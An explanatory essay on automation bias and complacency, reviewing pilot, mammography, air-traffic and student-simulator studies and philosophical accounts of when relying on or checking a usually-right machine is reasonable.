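# Automation Bias and Over-Trust in Machines: Epistemic Failure or Justified Deference?

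## What automation bias is and how it was found

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system, or to take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, when other available evidence shows that the system has made a mistake. Psychologists studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s, and researchers have since reported it in people who read mammograms, prescribe drugs and operate air-defence missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes harms to it ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Philosophers took up the subject more recently, and they disagree about what sort of failure it is and whether it is always one, since people have good reason to follow a source that is usually right.

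One of the earliest experiments, reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), compared flight simulator crews who used a traditional paper checklist with crews who used an electronic one. When the simulation included an engine fire, the electronic checklist identified the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots using the electronic checklist shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. Of those using the paper checklist, 25% made the same error.

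Those percentages may rest on very few people. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe a NASA simulator study of twelve airline crews with what look like the same three conditions: a paper checklist, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and an electronic one that marked completed items automatically. The engine fire seems likely to have been part of that study. If it was, and the crews were split evenly, each condition had four crews, and 75% against 25% could mean three crews against one.

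Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to read the aircraft's state from the checklist rather than from the aircraft's own systems. They thought performing the steps from memory had the same effect. Both practices make the procedure run more smoothly but reduce how much the crew looks at the engine.

Kathleen Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. Most later work cites the definition in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The definition covers the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. Here the rule is roughly "if the computer flags it, act; if it doesn't, carry on", and people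 follow it instead of checking the instruments against each other.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong instruction or answer from the system, as when the pilots shut down the healthy engine. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no warning sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

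Three related terms come from the same research. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, and so missing its failures. Complacency is about how someone monitors a system and automation bias is about what they do next, but the two are hard to distinguish in omission errors, where a pilot who has stopped looking at the altimeter also does nothing when no alarm comes. Parasuraman and Riley defined *misuse* in 1997 as overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. *Disuse* is the opposite fault, in which an operator trusts a system too little and so leaves it switched off or ignores it, even though it would do the job better than they can by hand.

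### The students and the gauges

The engine fire left open the possibility that people simply miss things when they are busy, with or without a computer. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme.

Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator that gave them three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving circular target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft, a continuous task that took most of their attention. They watched a map and, when their aircraft passed a marker, pressed one of two buttons according to the marker's colour. They also watched four gauges. When a pointer entered a red zone, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. Each student flew eight trials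 of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all.

Half of the students also had an automated aid, a panel on the screen that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that all the other instruments were 100% accurate. Every student in this group remembered the second point afterwards. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

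Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (about 3%). Both groups were equally busy, so workload cannot explain the difference. The scoring was equally lenient for both groups, counting any button press as noticing the event.

Commission errors were even more frequent. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six false directives, about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. There is no comparison figure for students without the aid, because they received no directives.

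Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the study to the industry as cause for alarm about cockpit design. Over the whole session, however, the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided students scored about 83 and the unaided about 72. On the other twelve, by subtraction, the aided students got between five and six right and the unaided nearly twelve. The aid therefore gained its users about eleven correct responses and lost them about six.

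The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, which fits badly with the idea that they were overly impressed by it. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the directives it gave, but the students put the figure at about 81 or 82%. They followed a device they believed was wrong nearly one time in five over instruments they knew were never wrong. Skitka and her colleagues attributed this kind of error mainly to a lapse in vigilance, while others attributed it to too much trust.

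These were students earning course credit, and no aircraft was going to crash. Professionals are not immune, though. The 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues used pilots of aircraft with electronic "glass" cockpits, and among them, as Jovchevski and colleagues report, the more experienced were the more prone to omission errors. (In mammography the pattern may run the other way: wrong advice from a decision-support system lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced seemed likeliest to follow it.)

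In a follow-up experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must check each one. Students who learned beforehand about omission and commission errors followed fewer of the six false directives, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

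### When an error counts as bias

In the laboratory, experimenters know that evidence against the aid is on the screen because they put it there. In a hospital or a cockpit, investigators have to establish case by case whether such evidence was available before they can classify the error. Suppose two pilots follow the same faulty navigation instruction. The first can see flight instruments that disagree with it, and the second has no contrary information. Their actions and the consequences are the same, but only the first pilot shows automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the presence of contradicting evidence as part of the concept, which makes sense because a bias is a fault in how somebody handles information, and the second pilot had no other information to handle. Without this condition, anyone misled by a broken instrument would count as biased.

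The contradicting evidence must also be *accessible*. Jovchevski and colleagues define this as inferential access, meaning that the person could have recognised the information as contradicting the system, given the expertise their role calls for and "optimal cognitive effort". The person need not have actually perceived the evidence, since that requirement would excuse everyone who never looked. But it isn't enough that some procedure for reaching the evidence existed, because an operator with forty alerts to clear in an hour will never open a log file four menus down. If bad design or an excessive workload makes checking unreasonably demanding, the condition fails and the resulting error is not automation bias.

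Modern cockpits show how hard it can be to draw this line. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that flying has changed from judging the world outside the window to keeping the displays inside consistent with one another. She attributes most errors in electronic cockpits to a failure to spot the one item that does not fit the rest. But the displays are layered, the same figures mean different things in different modes, and a simple-looking screen can hide much of the complexity. Her best-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33". In the active mode, those digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. This was confusion about modes more than automation bias in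 the strict sense, since the aircraft did what the pilots had instructed. It still raises the same difficulty, because the inconsistency was detectable but it is unclear how readily a competent crew could have found it.

The phrase "optimal cognitive effort" does not remove the difficulty. Nobody sustains optimal effort through an eight-hour shift, and if that were the only test, almost any evidence in the room would count as accessible. The exemption for unreasonable costs narrows what counts. Together, these conditions make the definition depend on a judgement about how much checking one can fairly ask of a person in that job, so the term "automation bias" already includes a standard of conduct.

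Looser definitions of automation bias omit the condition that contrary evidence was within reach. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the bias as trusting AI output without enough scrutiny, which would also cover people who had no such evidence. The report finds early evidence that reliance on current AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

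### Weak and strong forms

Jovchevski and colleagues call it *weak automation bias* when a person follows a system's wrong cue without consulting accessible evidence against it, and *strong automation bias* when the person attends to such evidence and follows the cue anyway. Attending here can mean anything from registering a contrary reading to forming a complete judgement of one's own.

Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. The example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained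 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 of these and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, though a sceptic may reply that some of those pathologists were unsure of themselves and deferred reasonably.

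The early experiments cannot separate the two forms. Skitka's report defines a commission error as following a directive either without verifying it or despite contrary indications, so a student who pressed the wrong button on the aid's instruction scored one error whether they had ignored the gauge or glanced at it and overruled it. The 65% rate therefore combines both cases in unknown proportions. This matters for judging the students, because looking at the gauge and siding with the machine differs from not looking and may not be a mistake.

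### Evidence, justification and deference

Assessing those mistakes requires some terms from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. The engine fire can illustrate these terms.

*Evidence* is whatever bears on whether a claim is true. For the claim "the left engine is on fire", the evidence includes the temperature reading of each engine, the fire lights and the line on the electronic checklist. The checklist is often good evidence, so the conflict in these cases is between different pieces of evidence. *Justification* is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, given the evidence a person has. A justified belief can be false. If a pilot's instruments all indicate a fire in the left engine, it is reasonable for the pilot to believe it is burning, even if every instrument has failed and there is no fire.

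A *defeater* is information that takes such justification away. There are two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite conclusion. If the right engine's temperature is climbing and the left engine's is normal, the pilot has a reason to think the checklist has named the wrong engine. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the source is unreliable in this case, without supporting another answer. A pilot who learns that the checklist's sensors lost power a minute ago has lost their reason for picking the left engine and no longer knows which one is burning.

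*Reliance* is acting or believing on the basis of a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. A pilot who despises a checklist can still rely on it because regulations require it. *Deference* is treating a source's judgement as more authoritative than one's own because of who or what gave it, as when a patient drops their own theory about a rash after hearing the dermatologist's. *Over-trust* is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. The students in the 1999 experiment relied on their aid, but it is less clear that they deferred to it, since many may have formed no judgement of their own to set aside, and their estimates of its reliability were too low.

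We can use any of these words without deciding whether the students were at fault. Deferring to an expert is often reasonable, and a single false output does not show that relying on a system was a mistake. The aided students handled more events correctly than the others, but they also followed false instructions that they could have caught by glancing at a gauge. It is unclear what, if anything, a person does wrong by following a machine that is usually right.

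## What reason a machine's answer gives for believing it

A machine that is usually right gives its user some reason to believe its answers. One common model of that reason treats an answer as an instrument reading, like a thermometer's. The other treats it as something like testimony from a person who is in a position to know.

### Readings and testimony

A thermometer reading supports a belief about the temperature because mercury rises with heat and somebody has calibrated the scale. Juan Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* quotes a general definition that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in a 2020 talk. An instrument provides a basis for knowing a fact when it contains an accurate representation of that fact, or of another fact that entails it, and a reliable process formed the representation. A process is reliable if it produces a high proportion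 of accurate representations. The user has to know what the instrument measures, read it correctly and use it under the conditions in which it works.

Testimony comes from another person. A co-pilot who says that the left engine is on fire means to inform the captain, takes responsibility for the claim and can explain it if asked. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the captain needs before believing it. David Hume thought we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that they are usually right. Thomas Reid thought we may believe what people tell us until we have reason to doubt it. On either view, the listener has to watch for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

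An electronic checklist names an engine in words, much as a co-pilot would, but nobody has looked at the engine and vouched for the statement. The programmers answer for the system in general and had no opinion about that engine on that day. Reid's permission rests on a general human tendency to tell the truth, which gives no support here. The user needs evidence that the system is usually right about this kind of question, which is what Hume asked of witnesses and what the instrument model asks anyway. (Whether anyone can trust a machine, as opposed to relying on it, is a further dispute.)

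People can shift from one model to the other without noticing. Durán describes forensic experts who use face-matching software as one aid among several, with DNA evidence as a safeguard. He argues that when there is no DNA evidence, people increasingly treat the software as a source of knowledge in its own right.

### Reliability without insight

Somebody understands why a thermometer's reading follows the temperature, but nobody can follow the steps from input to output in much modern software. Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take this to mean that the person cannot access every step and could not check them all in the time available. They were writing about computer simulations, and they accept that most scientific computation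 is opaque to everyone. We could not justifiably believe the results of such computation if we had to survey the steps first.

Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*. It adapts a theory of Alvin Goldman's on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Since nobody can inspect the process, the grounds for calling it reliable have to come from outside, and Durán and Formanek name four sources:

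- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes what it should and whether its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts these "reliability indicators" into three types: a program's technical performance, its use of scientific concepts and theories, and the debate and testing through which communities accept or reject its results. He compares this to our reliance on a microscope. We rely on one because its makers used the laws of optics, trained observers know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute an observation.

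A high score covers only the technical type, and Durán uses a notorious 2016 case to argue that it is not enough. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, but the score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. He objects that no theory of crime went into the network, so its accuracy at sorting photographs cannot justify the belief that a given person is a criminal.

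A reliabilist could reply that if the network were right about 95% of new faces, it would be reliable whether or not a sound theory supported it. I think this is correct, but it depends on the network being that accurate on new faces, and Durán himself doubts that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs. A sound theory is valuable partly as evidence about untested cases, and Wu and Zhang had no such evidence.

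The theory is less clear about what the user has to know. Durán defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He calls the view externalist because the indicators of reliability lie outside the algorithm, but the definition as worded also doesn't require the user to know about them. A clerk who has read the validation report and a clerk who has never heard of validation would then be equally justified, although the second would have believed a worthless system just as readily.

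### Rare errors and what they reveal

Humphreys, who once favoured a reliabilist view, came to think that some errors are too rare to change a system's success rate yet so egregious that we should stop calling the system reliable. He called them "statistically insignificant but serious errors". If face-matching software with an excellent record wrongly places one innocent person at a crime scene, he would have us stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has hardly changed.

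Durán adds the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into Flight 501. Its guidance software, taken from the Ariane 4, failed to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the number was too large. The software was reliable by a count of past successes, which included every Ariane 4 flight.

Durán accepts that the challenge is a real one. In reply, he separates random errors from systematic ones. If an egregious error does not recur when somebody runs the program again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and the assessment can stand. If it does recur, something is wrong with the indicators. This test has a short reach. Many trained classifiers give the same answer to the same input every time, so almost any mistake of theirs would recur, and nobody can launch the same rocket twice. (Durán grants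 the second point and treats the Ariane failure as systematic.)

Durán proposes several remedies for systematic errors. Face-recognition software that worked well before the pandemic may fail on people in surgical masks. Its reliability depended on visible faces, so users should suspend their assessment until the masks come off or the software can handle them. Where the indicator was wrong from the start, as with the criminal faces, users must give it up once a better one is available. The hardest cases are those in which nobody thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán's remedy for such cases is scrutiny by the people involved, including doctors who check the patient's history. He admits that this partly returns the job to people and that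 checking every output would defeat the software's purpose, so he reserves such scrutiny for critical cases.

Humphreys's objection seems to me to combine two points. The terrible consequences of a false identification, such as sending someone to prison, bear on how much assurance we should want before acting, but they do not make the next identification less likely to be right. An absurd error, however, can show that the system has been following the wrong features, and then we should expect more errors in similar cases. The Ariane failure was a reason to distrust the software above a certain velocity, but it did not undermine the Ariane 4 record. On this reading, Durán's idea of conditional reliability answers much of the objection, provided someone can specify the conditions.

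### A loan system that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a bank uses software to predict whether loan applicants will repay. Nine-tenths of applicants have ordinary incomes, and for them the software is right 98.9% of the time. The other tenth have irregular incomes, from freelance or seasonal work, and for them it is right only 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%.

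Loan software predicts that a freelance musician will default, and the loan officer believes it because the software is right 95% of the time. That figure is accurate, but it is the wrong reason to trust this prediction, because most of the correct predictions are about applicants unlike her. Among 1,000 applicants, the software makes about 50 errors. About 40 of them involve the 100 applicants with irregular incomes, and only 10 involve the other 900. The software is therefore right about 60% of the time for applicants like the musician, which may be worse than having no software. If 70% of applicants with irregular incomes repay, an officer who predicted repayment for all of them would be right more often than the software.

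The officer can see this only if they know both that accuracy varies with the type of income and that the musician's income is irregular. Together, these facts are an undercutting defeater because they remove the support the prediction seemed to give without showing that the musician will repay. The officer does not need the exact figure of 60%. Learning that the developers had tested the software almost entirely on salaried people would be reason enough to give up the 95% figure, though it would not provide a precise replacement.

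Loan officers are unlikely to learn this on the job. An officer who sees twenty applications a day will see only about two from people with irregular incomes, and nobody finds out whether the applicants the bank turned away would have repaid.

Deciding how finely to divide the cases is harder. Durán borrows a formula from the philosopher William Alston, which says that a reliable instrument would usually give favourable results "over an appropriate range of cases", but the formula doesn't specify which range is appropriate. The officer could narrow the group from people with irregular incomes to musicians, then to cellists with a mortgage, until it has one member and no success rate. A workable rule is to use the narrowest group whose defining features plausibly affect accuracy and for which enough results are available to estimate it.

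### Whether an output is a reason to act

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* (2025), the philosopher Dina Babushkina asks the same question from the position of the person deciding. In her example, you may adopt an animal if it is a dog, but you cannot see it. You have only the output of an image classifier with a high advertised success rate, which gives a percentage score for "dog". You do not know that the success rate holds only for pictures composed like the ones its developers used. Every wolf in their pictures stood in snow, so the network identifies wolves by the background.

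Babushkina argues that sincerely believing the animal is a dog does not justify taking it home. Adopting it is right only if it is a dog, so you have to ask whether the machine's output is a good reason to believe that. If the output is not a good reason, you lack sufficient reason to choose either way. She considers this evaluation a moral duty as well as a rational one, and says it must come before you act, while you can still prevent the harm. A loan officer would therefore have to evaluate the output before deciding on a loan, and not only ask who will take the blame if the loan goes bad.

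She then makes a much stronger claim: because such systems match patterns and do not aim at truth, a correct belief based on one is largely a matter of luck, and nobody should use one in decisions without another way to validate the result. She compares relying on the output to asking a stranger or flipping a coin, which might give you some reason to believe the answer but no guarantee.

Loan software that is right about ordinary incomes 98.9% of the time gives a reason to believe its answer, unlike a coin toss, whose result doesn't depend on whether the animal is a dog or a wolf. Thermometers don't aim at truth and doctors don't offer guarantees, yet we have reason to believe both. The duty to evaluate the output doesn't depend on the stronger claim that the output gives no reason for belief. An officer who knows that the 98.9% figure applies to the applicant has met that duty and has a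 good reason to believe the prediction. Whether that reason should replace the officer's own judgement or be weighed with it is a separate question.

The animal example is harder because you have no way of learning about the snow. Babushkina advises looking for other confirmation or accepting that you are taking a chance.

### What silence is worth

An alarm that stays quiet also gives its user evidence. How much depends on how often it sounds when there is a fault (the detection rate, *d*), how often it sounds when there is none (the false-alarm rate, *f*) and how probable a fault was to begin with (*p*). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault given silence is

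*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 20 of 1,000 flights have a fault, and an alarm detects 90% of faults but also sounds on 5% of healthy flights. The alarm stays quiet on 2 of the faulty flights and 931 of the healthy ones, so silence lowers the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.2%. If the alarm detected only 50% of faults, silence would lower the probability only to about 1.1%. If it sounded equally often with and without a fault, silence would not change the probability at all.

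False alarms weaken the evidence from both a mark and the absence of one. Suppose software marks 90% of cancers but also 73% of healthy cases. A mark then raises the odds of cancer by less than a quarter, while the absence of a mark cuts them by nearly two-thirds. The absence of a mark is more informative than a mark, but only because marks are almost worthless as evidence. If the software still marked 90% of cancers but only 5% of healthy cases, the absence of a mark would cut the odds by nearly nine-tenths.

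Those figures are close to the ones reported for a real aid of the early 2000s, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave twenty readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the software's marks. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking the wrong place in 11 and nothing in 9. The readers recalled so few of the cancers for further tests that the researchers showed the same cases, without marks, to nineteen other readers.

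| Cases | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers, wrongly marked (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers, unmarked (9) | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 88% | 94% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those, readers without the aid still detected more of the cancers it left unmarked (54% against 33%) and more of those it marked wrongly (67% against 55%). On the 27 unmarked cases, each reader with the aid missed about two more cancers than a reader without it, and recalled about one fewer healthy woman.

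The readers with and without the aid were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random. Those with the aid recalled fewer cases in every row, even among the cancers that the software had marked correctly, so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That would not easily explain why the gap was widest where there were no marks. A later study by Taplin and colleagues supports the effect. It had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without an aid, and they too were less likely to identify visible, unmarked cancers with the aid than without it.

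It is harder to say what the readers were thinking. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, offers several explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked films less carefully. They may have noticed something ambiguous and taken a missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, despite a warning on the device's label. Or, because they knew they would see the marks later, they may have become less inclined to recall doubtful cases on first look, in which case a missing mark never changed their minds. The recall rates are consistent with all three explanations, but observers saw some readers use a missing mark as evidence against recall, so the second accounts for at least some decisions.

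Such a reader was not necessarily reasoning badly. All twenty readers who had the aid had taken part in an earlier trial of it, in which a third of the cases were cancers. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, the software left one or two cancers and six to eleven healthy cases unmarked, so an unmarked case had an 8% to 25% chance of being cancer. In the new set the chance was 33%. The researchers deliberately did not tell the readers that the software would do worse, and of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Like the loan officer, the readers were applying a success rate from one range of cases to another without the information that would have shown them the difference.

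Even in ordinary use, the average detection rate can mislead a reader who is unsure. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software in the earlier trial tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled unaided and to miss the ones they would have missed. A 90% detection rate averages over easy and difficult cancers, but a reader hesitating over a faint shadow needs the rate for cancers that look like that. If the software marks only half of those, the absence of a mark is much weaker evidence that the shadow is not cancer than the 90% rate suggests.

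## When it is rational not to check

A loan officer who knows how often the software is wrong about similar applicants still has to decide whether to check its prediction. Checking might mean going through bank statements or calling a client, which takes time away from other applications. Sometimes the likely benefit is too small to justify the effort.

### What a check is worth

Let *r* be the system's reliability for the kind of case in hand, so that 1 − *r* is the chance that its answer is wrong. Let *d* be the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*. On average a check saves (1 − *r*) × *d* × *L*, so it is worth making when

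(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the bank example, the software is right for 98.9% of applicants with ordinary incomes, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and for 60% of those with irregular incomes. If a check costs 3 and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs 100, checking an applicant with an ordinary income saves 0.011 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.88 on average, less than the check costs. Checking an applicant with an irregular income saves 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32, more than ten times the cost. An officer who knew only the overall accuracy of 95% would calculate an average saving of 4 and check everyone.

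| Applications checked | Errors that get through, per 1,000 | Average cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5.0 |
| All | 10 | 4.0 |
| A random tenth | 46 | 4.9 |
| The tenth with irregular incomes | 18 | 2.1 |
| A tenth, all with ordinary incomes | 49 | 5.2 |

Checking everyone is better than checking no one, but checking only the irregular incomes costs about half as much as checking everyone. In each of the last three rows, officers check 10% of cases, so a manager who recorded only how often they checked could not tell the best policy in the table from the worst, which is worse than never checking. Where errors cluster like this, the usual fault is probably checking the wrong cases, which an average checking rate does not show.

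The calculation leaves out the possibility that an officer who reviews a correct prediction will wrongly overrule it. Suppose this happens in 1% of such reviews and also causes a loss of 100. For applicants with ordinary incomes, nearly every prediction is correct, so each check adds an expected loss of about 0.99 and prevents a loss of only 0.88. Checking those applications would then be a mistake even if it took no time.

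The answer also depends on whose losses *L* includes. If the software wrongly predicts that the freelance musician will default, the bank loses the interest on one loan, while she may lose the chance to buy a house. If the bank counts only its own loss and puts it at 5, checking an irregular income saves 1.6 but costs 3, so it is not worth doing. The officer who skips the check is then applying the rule correctly, but with a value of *L* that omits the applicant's loss.

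The rule also applies to the students who followed false directives in Skitka's simulator. A look at the right gauge would almost certainly have exposed the error. Since the directives were wrong 6% of the time, looking was worthwhile if avoiding a wrong response was worth more than about 17 glances. By the students' own estimate of the aid's reliability, the threshold was only five or six glances. It is hard to say exactly how much a glance set them back, since each one took attention from the target they were tracking. But they would have had to value a correct response very little to justify not looking.

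### Complacency and the optimal observer

Researchers who call an operator complacent have usually pointed to failures the operator missed. The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency, because an operator with several instruments to watch cannot look at them all at once, and would miss some failures even with the best possible division of attention. They argued, as Moray did again in a 2003 paper, that we may infer complacency only if the operator monitors the system less than an optimal observer would. An optimal observer decides how often to look at each instrument by weighing its chance of failing, how serious a missed failure would be and the demands of other tasks. Moray called people who look more often than this "sceptical", and those who look as often as an optimal observer "eutactic".

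A detection rate can be a misleading measure of how well someone monitors a machine. Suppose a gauge that goes wrong shows an abnormal reading for ten seconds and then resets itself. Someone who looks at it every 30 seconds will catch about a third of the failures, however attentive they are when they look. To catch them all, they would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes. If there are two failures in that time, each one caught takes 30 glances. If there are seven, each takes about nine. To judge whether catching one in three is poor monitoring, we therefore also need to know how many glances it is worth making to catch a failure.

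The same problem affects measures of how people use AI assistants. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, considers an assistant whose answers are correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%. For some users the best policy is to accept every answer unchecked. If a partly correct answer counts as half an error, those users still have an average "overreliance" score of 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. Biswas therefore prefers to measure *regret*, which is how much worse a person's choices were, on average, than the best ones available, and which is zero for these users.

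Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling operators "complacent" blamed them unfairly. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The article also discusses a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who proposed replacing the term with "risk perception" and "risk tolerance". Somebody who skips a check may have underestimated the chance of an error, which means using the wrong value for *r* in the checking rule. Or they may have the right value for *r* and accept the risk because *L* is low or *c* is high, which may not be a mistake.

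### The experiments with engine gauges

Moray and Inagaki's argument has to account for the experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993. Participants in a simple flight simulation kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, managed its fuel and watched four engine gauges. When a gauge showed an abnormal value, an automated system usually reset it. When the system failed, the participant had ten seconds to step in.

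Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The system corrected 87.5% of them in every block for one group, leaving two for the participant to catch, and 56.25% in every block for another, leaving seven. For two further groups, it alternated between these levels from one block to the next. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions the system missed, compared with 82% for those with variable reliability. People who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly all of them.

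That last result is less damaging to Moray's position than it may seem. It shows that the failures were easy to see, but people with nothing else to do lose almost nothing by watching a gauge. Under the rule, they should watch it all the time, as they did.

The comparison between the groups is harder to explain as good management of attention, because an optimal observer would have watched the least reliable system most closely. Participants whose system stayed at the lower level had seven failures in each block, compared with an average of 4.5 for those whose system alternated and two for those whose system stayed at the higher level. Yet the participants with seven failures did no better than the group with two, and much worse than the group with the alternating system. It looks as if an unchanging system, even a poor one, made people stop watching it.

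However, this result did not hold up in a later repeat of the experiment, which had 24 participants and used a camera to track their eyes. Participants with the constantly poor system detected about as many failures as those with the alternating one, and only those with the constantly good system did badly. In the blocks where the constantly good and alternating systems both worked 87.5% of the time, participants with the alternating system still did better. But they had recently been through bad blocks and could not know that this one was good, so they had reason to look more often. With only six people in each group, neither version of the experiment is conclusive.

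The eye-tracking also showed that participants with the constantly good system left longer gaps between looks at the gauges. The gaps grew over the first half hour and then shrank towards those of the other groups. The four groups gave similar ratings of their trust in the system, though the study was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied Moray's test to earlier data, which appear to be from this repeat. They built a model that assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the three tasks, then found the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the system was. The arithmetic of the ten-second gauge suggests how this could happen, even though a more reliable system would seem to need less checking.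 If missing a failure is worse than making 30 glances, it is worth looking every ten seconds whether there are two failures in ten minutes or seven. Reliability affects the best strategy only when missing a failure matters less than that.

By this standard, the people with the constantly good system monitored less efficiently than the others but improved as the session went on. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not cause their poor performance, because a complacent operator should get worse with time. This is a good argument against the idea that a long run of successes gradually lulled them. But it doesn't clear them by Moray's test, under which anyone who monitors less than an optimal observer would is complacent, even if they are improving. They looked less often than the other groups and performed worse as a result, although the best strategy was the same for all groups.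 For at least the first half hour, that looks like complacency in Moray's sense.

### Looking without noticing

Moray's test relies on measuring where people look. In 1997 Jacqueline Duley and colleagues placed the automated gauges on the same part of the screen as the tracking task, where participants were already looking. If participants had missed failures because moving their eyes took too much effort, this should have solved the problem, but they still missed them. A person can evidently look straight at an abnormal reading without taking it in, and eye-tracking data would make that person appear to be monitoring very well.

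A defender of Moray could reply that attention is also scarce, and that people who ignore a gauge in front of them are saving their attention for the joystick. That may be true, but unless we can separately measure how much attention monitoring takes, we can explain any missed failure by supposing that noticing it would have taken too much. The test then no longer distinguishes an optimal observer from a careless one.

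Looking seems to matter for professionals too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) had experienced air traffic controllers work in a simulator with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. This links missed failures to less frequent looking more directly than a detection score can. It doesn't show that the controllers looked too little, because looking less is sensible when an aid is usually right, even if it means sometimes missing a failure.

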